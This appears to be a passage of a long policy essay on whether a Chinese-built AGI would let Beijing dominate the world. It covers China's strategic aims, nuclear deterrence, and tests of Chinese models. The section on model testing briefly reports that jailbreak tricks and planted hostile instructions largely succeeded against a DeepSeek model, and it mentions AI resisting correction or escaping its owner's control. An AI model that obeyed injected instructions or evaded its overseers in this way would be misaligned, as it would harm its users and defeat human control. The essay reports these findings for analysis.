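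The chip programme might be preparation for AGI, but China would want its own chips anyway for its army, phones and cars. The programme therefore can't show whether the state is trying to build AGI.

Computing power is the sign to watch most closely, but the evidence on it has become harder to interpret. In October 2026 the Party and the State Council called for a single national computing network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu Yunjie, an engineer who works on such networks, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI training spread over sites 2,000 kilometres apart had reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that holds for very large models, the government could one day combine its scattered computing centres for one very large training run. It could also use the network to rent spare capacity to hospitals and car makers, which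 is closer to what Liu describes. When Xi visited a computing hub the following week, he warned against disorderly expansion and wasteful competition. This suggests he doesn't think every additional chip matters, although he might also say it if he wanted to concentrate chips in fewer places.

There is little sign of secrecy so far. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download many of their best models, and publish detailed reports on how they made them. A government that regarded these models as early versions of a decisive weapon would surely stop this. Beijing's reported warning to AI researchers not to travel to the United States is a small step toward secrecy.

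A secret project would, of course, try to leave no such signs, so their absence is only partly reassuring. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a large hidden AGI programme, and that such a programme would by now have had a 70% chance of giving itself away through chip purchases, power stations or the disappearance of well-known scientists. If there has been no sign of it, the chance falls to

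(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The inputs are guesses, and the result would be higher for a small programme that is easy to hide. It would also have to be recalculated if, for example, Zhipu stopped publishing its research and a state data centre suddenly had 200,000 chips for a customer nobody would name.

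## What would Beijing do with overwhelming power?

Scholars disagree about how much power Beijing wants. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, thinks it wants to replace the United States as the world's leading state. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, three political scientists, think it wants little beyond its own borders and the territory it already claims. None of them was writing about a China that no other country could resist, so their evidence bears only indirectly on the fifth step of the world-control claim, that Beijing would use a decisive strategic advantage to dominate.

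### A plan to displace America

In *The long game*, the introduction to his book, Doshi (2021) draws on a database of Party documents that he collected from libraries, Chinese online sellers, and bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents include memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. The Party states its main decisions in set phrases with a fixed order of authority, and Doshi tracks how these phrases change over time. He also compares the texts with what China's institutions and armed forces did.

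In Doshi's theory, a leading state can control other states by forcing them to obey, rewarding them for obeying, or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising state first weakens the leading state's control over it, then builds its own control over its neighbours, and finally tries to do both worldwide. He thinks China has changed strategy each time its view of American power suddenly shifted.

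| Period | What changed Beijing's view of America | Strategy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | Weaken American power over China | Missiles, submarines and mines |
| 2008–2016 | The financial crisis | Build Chinese power in Asia | Aircraft carriers, the Belt and Road programme |
| Since 2017 | Brexit, Trump's election, later the pandemic | Do both worldwide | A search for distant military bases and a lead in AI |

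If the strategy succeeded, American troops might leave Japan and South Korea, China would take Taiwan, and its neighbours would defer to it. Farther away, Doshi expects "partial hegemony" in parts of the developing world, which might gradually extend to richer countries. He thinks this order would be harsher and less liberal than the American one, but his theory is about how a rising state can establish it without war. That is much closer to winning a cold war than to the conquest Aschenbrenner fears, so citing Doshi as proof of a plan to rule the world overstates his claim.

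Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies the Chinese military at Stanford, finds Doshi's account convincing up to 2016 and debatable after that. In *China's Grand Strategy*, Mastro (2022) points out that the stages overlap. China set up a forum with African governments in 2000 and a security organisation with Russia and Central Asian states in 2001, years before Doshi says the building stage began. She also thinks he never shows that Beijing planned the sequence in advance. In her reading, China wanted power so that it could decide later how to use it. She compares this to crossing a river by feeling for the stones, a maxim associated with Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms.

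Mastro's reading makes step five harder to judge than Doshi's does, though it may sound more reassuring. If China's leaders are building up power before they decide how to use it, there is no decision yet for researchers to find in the archives.

### The case for limited aims

In *What Does China Want?* (2025; introduction reprinted by Pekingnology), Kang, Wong and Chan analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They used software to search the *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and leaders' speeches for the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and that its leaders worry more about trouble at home than about gaining power abroad.

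*What China Doesn't Want*, a version for general readers by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), gives some of the counts. The phrase about the East rising gets a lot of attention in Washington but appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Cooperation was the main theme in the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. Kang, Wong and Chan also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and found none that expressed a wish to set the world's rules alone.

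Their evidence about territory is stronger, because giving up land costs more than making a speech. At its height, the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, held 13 million square kilometres. China today has about 9.4 million and isn't trying to recover most of the rest, which now belongs to Russia, Mongolia and other neighbours. It gave up disputed land to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Its claim to Taiwan is also much older than the island's chip factories. In 1895 the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang told Japan that Taiwan could not be ceded, although he then had to cede it. (Doshi opens with Li too, but quotes an 1872 memorandum about "great changes not seen in three thousand years", a phrase Xi has since adapted.)

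### Do speeches reveal aims?

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a China specialist, objected in a letter to the journal that had published the article that the data show only what China *says* it wants (*Correspondence*, 2026). Kang and colleagues had expected this objection and answered that Beijing at least wants its own people to believe these statements, since even primary schools teach them. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government can teach something it doesn't believe.

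Pekingnology, a newsletter that defends the article, argues that the teaching matters even if it is insincere. If a government tells 1.4 billion people for decades that their country never seeks hegemony, it will suffer politically for openly doing the opposite. This argument is reasonable for China today but much weaker for a government with a decisive strategic advantage, which could censor the news more thoroughly than now and would have less to fear from its citizens' disappointment.

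One reader of the newsletter thought official speeches would look much the same whether or not China had secret ambitions. He wrote that countries that came to dominate others usually talked beforehand about protecting trade, reuniting their people or resisting someone else's empire. Imperial Japan promised Asia a "co-prosperity sphere". If so, counting peaceful phrases in speeches can't show whether Doshi or Kang is right about China.

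Counting Xi's references to the United States can also mislead, because Beijing usually attacks it through euphemisms, as Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). A search for "the United States" will therefore miss some of Xi's attacks and give too much weight to his polite remarks. *The Use of So-Called as a Propaganda Device in China* avoids part of this problem by searching for a term of disapproval instead. It examines more than 45,000 articles from 2003 to 2022 by Xinhua, the official news agency, that contain "so-called" or its Chinese equivalent. Xinhua used the phrase for challenges to China's sovereignty throughout the period, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But rivalry with the United States became a more important theme, which fits Doshi's view better. Articles for foreigners put more emphasis on cooperation.

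Kang and colleagues probably also understate how openly China wants to lead. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* quotes a Chinese announcement that the country would "lead the reform of the global governance system". Kang and colleagues would answer that Beijing wants a larger role inside the United Nations, not to replace it. That is true, but a country can change an institution a great deal from inside.

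Minran Liu, who teaches international relations in Queensland, asks people who expect Chinese domination what evidence would change their minds. In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he complains that they can treat almost anything as confirmation, including China's fear of being contained. Kang and colleagues should have to answer the same question. New claims to land that no earlier Chinese government had claimed would count against Kang's view. Doshi's view would be weaker if American power in Asia declined and China did not use the opportunity to coerce its neighbours.

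### What China has done with the power it has

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. The two armies kept clashing at the border for much of the 1980s, and in 1988 Chinese ships killed 64 Vietnamese in a fight over a reef. In 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in a Himalayan valley, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. This is a short list for a great power. Since 1979 the United States has fought in Panama, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Iran, among other places.

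China uses pressure short of war much more often than it goes to war. In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu criticises Kang and colleagues for relying on China's words when its conduct is plain to see. China has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea and harassed foreign ships there. It sends government vessels to islands that Japan controls, has encroached on Bhutan, and punished Australia economically for requesting an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Kang and colleagues agree that China often bullies its neighbours, but they distinguish this from trying to conquer them.

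Roy thinks this distinction misses what most of the region fears, which is "Finlandization". During the Cold War, Finland kept its independence but avoided annoying the Soviet Union. China could similarly gain a veto over its neighbours' policies without occupying them. An AGI that improved Chinese hacking, spying and economic pressure would help with this long before it could defeat a nuclear power.

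Roy also argues that worries at home can cause aggression abroad. Mao entered the Korean War in 1950 partly because he feared his new regime would not survive with an American ally on its border. Roy interprets the encroachment on Bhutan as punishment for sheltering Tibetan refugees. So even if Kang and colleagues are right that Beijing mostly cares about staying in power, its neighbours may not be safe. Zenobia Chan, one of those colleagues, seems to accept part of this. The subtitle of her *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026) says that Beijing's search for stability creates uncertainty around the world.

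#### Taiwan

Both sides of the dispute agree that China wants Taiwan. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* calls control of the island Beijing's one clear foreign policy aspiration and says much of the military build-up would help China invade or blockade it. Griffith University's *Half right, all wrong* says Beijing would prefer to gain the island through economic incentives and gradual pressure, with force as a risky alternative.

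A decisive strategic advantage would remove most of that risk, so a forced takeover of Taiwan is the easiest prediction to make about a China with overwhelming power. More than 23 million people would lose their self-government. The takeover would not show that Beijing wanted anything beyond Taiwan. Kang and colleagues say China does not threaten the existence of countries "that it does not already claim sovereignty over". Roy notes that this is little comfort to the Taiwanese.

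#### Nuclear weapons

When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one, a promise the United States has never made. For decades its arsenal was small enough to make the promise believable. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile is about 3,700.

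China may want an arsenal that could survive an American attack, especially as American missile defences and sensors improve. Or it may want to keep America out of a war over Taiwan by raising the nuclear risk. The same missiles would serve both purposes. The pledge is weak evidence of how China would act with overwhelming power, because a country that can win without nuclear weapons has no need to break it.

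#### Surveillance technology

In 2019 Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 that used it from American companies. The Chinese exports help governments watch their citizens, and some may let Beijing watch too. But the buyers include democracies, and the sellers are companies seeking profit. Mastro's description of Chinese diplomacy, that China does not promote autocracy but behaves in ways that make the world safer for autocracies, also fits these exports quite well.

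### Restraint under constraint

China has never had the kind of power described in step five. Throughout this period it has faced a stronger American navy, a much larger American nuclear arsenal, and neighbours that were allied with the United States or had weapons of their own. It may have shown restraint because it doesn't want to dominate, or only because trying would have been too risky.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would dominate other countries if it could do so safely. A government with that ambition would still have had good reason to avoid a major war since 1979, so say it had an 80% chance of doing so. A government without the ambition would certainly have avoided one. The record then lowers the 50% to

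(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

or 44%. Four decades without a major war barely change the estimate, because both kinds of government would probably have behaved in the same way.

Kang and colleagues argue more convincingly that China's claims have stayed about the same while its power has grown enormously. Its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. If ambition simply rose with power, some new demands should have appeared by now. Roy replies that the new claims are small because the old ones were already vast, and that China enforces them more aggressively than before. One of the letters from Doshi and colleagues similarly says that China takes more risks as its abilities grow, even if its aims have not changed. All this evidence comes from a period when other countries could still resist China, and a decisive strategic advantage would give it far more power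 than it has had so far.

Earlier Chinese history doesn't settle the question either. Kang and colleagues mention the size of the Qing empire to show how much land China has stopped claiming. But the Qing had acquired much of that land by conquering weaker peoples in Central Asia when nobody nearby could stop them. They also left Korea and Vietnam largely to govern themselves, despite being much stronger than either. And an eighteenth-century empire is a poor guide to how the Communist Party would act today.

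The same uncertainty applies to every other country. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, but it had few bombs at first and a war would have been terrible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, America had no equal. It annexed no country, but it frequently used force abroad, and in 2003 it overthrew Iraq's government over weapons that turned out not to exist. This would have been hard to predict in 1985 from how America behaved under Soviet pressure. In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) asked about a rising power's future intentions, which is a different question from what it wants now.

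Overwhelming power also changes a government's motives. It removes some reasons for aggression, because a country that nobody can attack needs no buffer states or preventive wars, but it adds a strong reason to keep the advantage. If another country could build its own superintelligence a year later, the leading country would have to accept a rival or prevent one. Prevention might mean inspecting foreign data centres, controlling the supply of chips, and threatening governments that refused. Even a Chinese leadership with only the limited aims that Kang and colleagues describe could decide that its safety required these measures, as could an American president.

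That would be a kind of domination, though possibly a narrow one. Beijing might forbid rival AI projects, take Taiwan and punish foreign critics, while leaving Brazil to run its own schools and elections. Even if Beijing did none of this deliberately, China's size would affect every other country. In *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2026) distinguish the adjustments that China's economy already forces on other countries from a deliberate attempt to change the world order. If China used AGI throughout its economy, those adjustments could become much larger.

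On this evidence, Beijing seems likely to use some coercion against other countries if its advantage is large, easy to use and in danger of disappearing. Direct rule over the world seems much less likely, because nothing in the Party's record suggests that it wants to govern foreigners.

### The values inside Chinese models

Chinese AI models provide a different kind of evidence, since the state influences how companies train them. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check this with a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample. To limit evasiveness, the standard also requires a second bank of questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model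 may refuse no more than 5% of those.

In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, while those from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Some of the difference may be an unintended result of training on censored text. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between languages within the same model, so the companies' own choices probably matter too.

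In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, published a broader test of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have changed the answers. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English.

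The Trump administration had told CAISI to look for Party talking points in Chinese models, and the test did not count misleading claims by the American government. The result therefore can't show which country's models are more biased overall, though this doesn't make it wrong.

Some of the censorship seems to be shallow. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave a DeepSeek model 646 sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The model had evidently learned the facts and also learned not to repeat them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

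#### Are Chinese models more aggressive?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested how AI models handle foreign policy. Its researchers wrote 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, alliances and cooperation, then varied the countries involved to produce about 66,000 multiple-choice questions, which they put to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2 was one of the most likely to recommend escalation, and CSIS later found that DeepSeek's V3 also tended to recommend it.

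But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model from Meta were also among the more escalatory, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious. The models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A Chinese model that had learned to favor Chinese conquest should have recommended more escalation to China.

A model that chooses a blockade from a list of answers is predicting what a country would do, or what an adviser might say, and it gains nothing if the blockade succeeds. Repeating the Party's position on Taiwan is also a habit of speech. To show a drive for power, a test would have to find a model pursuing some aim across many tasks, for instance by acquiring computing power it didn't need or by resisting correction, and none of these studies measured that. The power-seeking argument also doesn't depend on the model's politics.

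CAISI's security results are also evidence against the idea that Chinese models are loyal agents of the Party. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in tasks it gave to AI agents, and agents using this DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents using the American models. A model this easy to manipulate is dangerous, but Beijing could not rely on it to carry out a plan.

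These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests do show that the Chinese state can influence what companies teach their models, and that it uses this influence mainly to protect its reputation. If a Chinese company built an AGI, officials would probably insist on shaping its values too. An AGI that managed people's news, schoolwork and legal advice could then spread the Party's view of history very effectively, wherever people used it. This would matter much more for censorship and propaganda than for conquest.

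### Worse than what?

The sixth step is the claim that Chinese domination would be worse than the alternatives. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted in April 2025, Tomás B. asked users of the forum LessWrong to justify this claim. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government. He is a citizen of neither country, and he thought that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Altman had treated the claim as an axiom. He asked people to assume that the AGI would serve the interests of whichever country built it, and to describe what life would be like for a foreigner under each country's AGI.

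Power might also remain shared, as it is now, with several countries having AGI and none able to dictate to the others. Many arguments for racing leave out this possibility and compare a Chinese victory only with an American one.

#### Repression

Jackson Wagner, one of the people who replied, thought the repression in Xinjiang was worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. He overlooks slavery, but the claim is plausible for recent decades. The Party also jails critics, censors the press, and cannot be voted out. If it extended even a mild form of this system to other countries, billions of people would lose freedoms they now have.

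Another user, sammyboiz, thought China would share the wealth from AGI more fairly, and said that fair distribution mattered at least a hundred times more than free speech. He argued that American wages have grown more slowly than productivity while the very rich have taken much of the gain. Wagner agreed that Xi seems to care about reducing poverty and inequality but did not think this settled the matter. A government can care about the poor and still refuse to let them complain. The Party's record also concerns Chinese citizens, so it doesn't show how the Party would share wealth with people in other countries.

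A Party that nobody could overthrow might censor less. Much of today's censorship exists because leaders fear where criticism could lead, and without that fear they might tolerate jokes, novels and even protests, although speech is worth less if it can never change anything. But few authoritarian governments have become more tolerant after making themselves secure, and the Party might keep policing opinion because it believes that is right.

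American domination might be less repressive, but foreigners would not necessarily have the same rights as Americans. A Kenyan cannot vote for the US president or easily sue the US government. American voters and courts protect Americans first, and they have often tolerated treatment of foreigners that they would not accept for Americans.

Shared power would help countries that want to avoid both systems, but it would not help the Uyghurs or anyone else oppressed by their own government.

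#### War

Judging by the record since 1979, the United States is more likely than China to attack another country. One LessWrong user, martinkunev, wrote that American talk of a new Manhattan Project resembled a call for global domination, since many Americans believe they know what is good for other people. Comparing the two countries' records is fair, but it has the same flaw as relying on China's record alone, because America had more freedom to act during those years. China might or might not have fought more wars with the same freedom.

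Once one country had overwhelming power, large wars might become rare, because no other country would have a chance of winning one. The years before that would be the most dangerous, whichever country was ahead. If countries shared power instead, the danger of a large war would continue indefinitely. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, if American protection disappeared in East Asia, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would probably acquire nuclear weapons, and China would not become supreme. More nuclear states would make conquest harder and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

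#### Openness to correction

Erich Grunewald argued on LessWrong that outsiders would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions or near-disasters in a Chinese project. He cited Beijing's suppression of information about the origins of Covid-19. The United States has a freer press, independent courts and many organisations that watch the government, so someone who discovers a serious danger has more places to report it. A Chinese engineer could warn his superiors, but if they ignored him, he would take a great risk by telling anyone else.

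Wagner added that China has far fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence. Mitchell Porter answered by citing a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. The report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and 11 research groups that had produced many of them. This shows that China has a real AI safety field, though probably still a smaller one than the West's.

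American institutions have these advantages now. Another user, sanyer, doubted that they would survive a superintelligence, for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman. Porter went further and thought the differences between human political systems would almost disappear beside a superintelligence. The culture and character of the people who built it might then matter more than the constitution they lived under.

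Over centuries, openness to correction could matter more than anything else on the list. People in 1800 tolerated slavery almost everywhere and gave women hardly any political rights. A government with permanent control then could have preserved those mistakes, and today's governments surely make some that nobody has noticed yet. The Party is less tolerant of new moral ideas than American society is, which is a strong reason to fear its permanent rule. Taiwan shares much of Chinese culture and has become a lively democracy, so the culture isn't the cause. But a permanent American government could also stop listening to new moral ideas. Shared power best protects openness to correction, because people can see how other countries live and no single government can impose its mistakes on everyone.

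#### How much worse?

I would be odd if everyone ranked these outcomes in the same way.

Someone who cares most about political freedom will fear the Party more than someone who cares most about poverty. A citizen of Taiwan has more to lose from Chinese domination than a citizen of Iran. People who think mainly about the distant future will worry less about today's injustices than about whether anyone could still correct them later.

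These judgements affect how much extinction risk a race is worth. Suppose two people both score human extinction at 0 and American domination at 70 out of 100, and agree that racing would make American domination 20 percentage points more likely and Chinese domination 20 points less likely. The first scores Chinese domination at 50, so for her the race gains 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The second scores it at 10, so for him the race gains 0.2 × 60 = 12 points. If any increase in the probability of extinction reduced the probability of American domination by the same amount, she should accept an increase of at most about 6 percentage points (4 ÷ 70), and he should accept at most about 17 (12 ÷ 70).

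They could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about a race that raised the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. Both would also have to reconsider if racing made shared power less likely, since each might score shared power higher than 70.

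## Would being first give one country control of the world?

The third step of the world-control claim is that building AGI before anyone else would give Beijing overwhelming power. The same reasoning applies to any country, so if it is wrong, an American AGI would not settle the contest for good either.

Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is unclear whether AI could ever give a country a decisive strategic advantage. People who think this is possible usually have one of four things in mind: AI could disable other countries' nuclear weapons, cripple those countries by hacking, design better weapons, or make one economy outgrow all the rest. Nuclear weapons matter most, because a country that can still destroy Shanghai or Chicago is very hard to rule, however badly it is losing in other ways.

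### Disarming a nuclear power

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning it could still destroy the attacker's cities after being struck first. In the podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers discuss how AI might remove this capability by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles that survive a first strike. These scenarios resemble Aschenbrenner's.

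World control would require doing this to every other nuclear power. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a state would need to disable all other nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the leader would have to disarm the other eight. This would be harder for China than for America, because the American arsenal is several times larger than China's. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

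The political scientist James Fearon thinks it very unlikely that anyone could manage this. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND, he points out that the attacker would have to sink every submarine at about the same moment as it hit the mobile launchers, the bombers and the buried stores of weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack.

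Some arithmetic shows how hard this is. Suppose the attacker has 100 separate targets and a 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Even at 99.9% per target, there is almost a 10% chance that something survives, and if that something is an American submarine, it carries about 20 missiles with several warheads each. The calculation assumes that each target survives or not independently of the others. In a real attack, one faulty sensor might spare a whole class of weapons.

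The defender would try to prevent this. Fearon lists many countermeasures, several of which need no AI. A country could build decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the enemy's territory. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, America, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. To get past missile defences, a country could use hypersonic missiles that change course at random or, if it no longer trusted its missiles, smuggle bombs in as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

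Lawfare adds that American nuclear weapons are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, and that churning seawater limits how far useful information from a submarine's engine noise can travel. Greater intelligence would not change that, though it might help someone extract more from a faint signal.

### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

The obvious reply to Fearon is that, being human, he can list only the obstacles that humans can think of. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. They also object to his remark that nobody can usefully define something that is, by hypothesis, beyond our imagination. Viruses killed people before modern medicine, when they too were hard to imagine.

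Fearon had expected something like this. He compares arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AGI can do anything that physics allows, every defence fails by assumption. He tries to set some limits, arguing that no machine will travel faster than light, or get the information it would need to predict a general's private coin toss or exactly how a complicated war will unfold. He adds that unlimited powers would be a poor reason to race, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

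Rendall and colleagues are right that these limits are loose. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the officers who control the missiles. But not knowing what a superintelligence could do is a reason to be unsure whether it would give a country a decisive advantage, and people who cite such an advantage as a reason to race usually sound much more certain.

A better objection is that if AI took over military research, the leader might jump years or decades ahead before its rival could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, imagines that America had built a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. It argues that America would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviets could hide their weapons better. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side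 to adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible.

For this to happen, the leader would have to invent the new sensors and weapons, build them in huge numbers and deploy them before the other side had added enough decoys, launchers and submarines. The defender has an advantage because it can start now with technology it already has. China's growing arsenal may be partly an example of this.

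### Hacking, drones and money

A cyberattack is the quickest of the other routes, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A country with a much better hacking AI might shut down another's power grid, banks and military communications in one night. To gain control this way, it would have to find weaknesses in many different systems at once, before the defender's own AI fixed them, and do lasting damage. Fearon thinks that cutting a nuclear state's communications would disable its weapons only for a while, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. A country can also keep its most important systems physically disconnected from any network, but the systems that transmit launch orders are harder to isolate and are therefore a more worrying target.

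Claude Mythos Preview gave America a real lead in hacking for about four months, if Zhipu's claim to have matched it in August is true. Nobody came noticeably closer to controlling the world in that time, although Anthropic wasn't trying to use the lead for that purpose.

Fearon says that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need production lines, and then thousands of decisions by people who disagree about how to use it. He thinks better targeting would generally help defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. But it might help China disable nearby American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from an opponent without nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AGI to bring more victories of that sort.

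Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between a country with superintelligence and the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The conquistadors were also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and by smallpox, so their victory doesn't show very clearly what technology can do by itself. New weapons would probably give a country control of the world only if robots could build robot factories very quickly, and the country would still have to deal with nuclear retaliation.

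Economic growth looks more plausible as a source of influence than as a means of conquest. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. If the leading country's economy then grew by 30% a year while its rival's grew by 3%, the leader would gain about 26% on its rival in the first year, which is a large gain but hardly enough to dominate it. After ten years, the leader's economy would have grown about tenfold relative to its rival's. Gaining control through growth would therefore depend on the rival staying without AGI for many years.

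Even then, a country could not easily turn its wealth into control over others. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and 7% of America's. Its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion so dangerous that neither America nor China can easily remove its government. A very rich AGI power could still buy friends and companies, and make poorer countries depend on its technology. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and they would have the most to fear.

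### How much is a lead worth?

One common way to measure AI progress is by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

When the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a four-month lead means the leader's AI can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can. If progress sped up so that the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks sixteen times as long.

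| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | about 3.4 times | 128 times |

Most recent estimates put China six to nine months behind America. People sometimes confuse this figure with the open-weight lag, the time between the best model that a company keeps to itself and the best one that anybody can download, because Chinese companies give away so many of their models. But the open-weight lag would overstate how far behind China was if a Chinese company kept its best model private, and understate it if an American company released a better open model than China's. Both measures usually rely on models that outsiders can test, so they can miss a lead that exists only inside a laboratory.

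A model that can do tasks 3.4 times as long does not make an army 3.4 times as strong. Tests of task length often use programming problems, which have clear answers and don't involve physical operations such as moving tanks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the race to AGI as separate from the contests for military power and for using AI in the economy. Even a small improvement could matter a great deal if it let a model find a way into an enemy's launch system, but an army with no drones for a model to control might gain very little from a large one.

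Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that AI at ability level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with AI at level 15, but not over one with AI at level 29. There might then be no single invention that wins the race. The outcome would depend on the size of the gap, which a competitor has several ways to keep small.

The most direct way for a rival to catch up is theft. AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three on a five-level security scale, where five means protection against the best-funded government hackers. They could not reach four or five within a few months. A spy who copied a finished model could wipe out a two-year lead in an afternoon. The thief would still need chips to run it, and a country with a tenth as many could run only about a tenth as many copies. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, is slower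 but needs no break-in. If extra computing power brings diminishing gains, staying ahead becomes harder than catching up.

Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that America could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow.

This would change if an intelligence explosion widened the gap faster than anyone could copy. The right-hand column of the table outlines what could happen then, though a system that improved so quickly might also escape its owner's control. At anything like the four-month pace, a lead of six to nine months seems much too short for any of the four routes. To conquer a nuclear power in that time, a country would need AI that sped up its factories nearly as much as its research.

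### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing to spell out what happens after America wins. In Gwern's scenario, America gets AGI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping then sees what he has missed, declares an emergency and orders a crash programme, which is easier now that everybody knows AGI is possible. America has perhaps a year before China catches up.

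A country that had AGI a year before China could use that year to sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, or try to get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China. It could also share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China had AGI too. Gwern doubts that a real government would choose any of the drastic options, and thinks that asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan. After 1945 some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. An attack might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the government was never going to launch one.

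Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer Beijing a deal while America is far ahead. This works only if Beijing thinks the lead will last. A government that expects to catch up in twelve months may prefer to wait, or to steal the model in the meantime.

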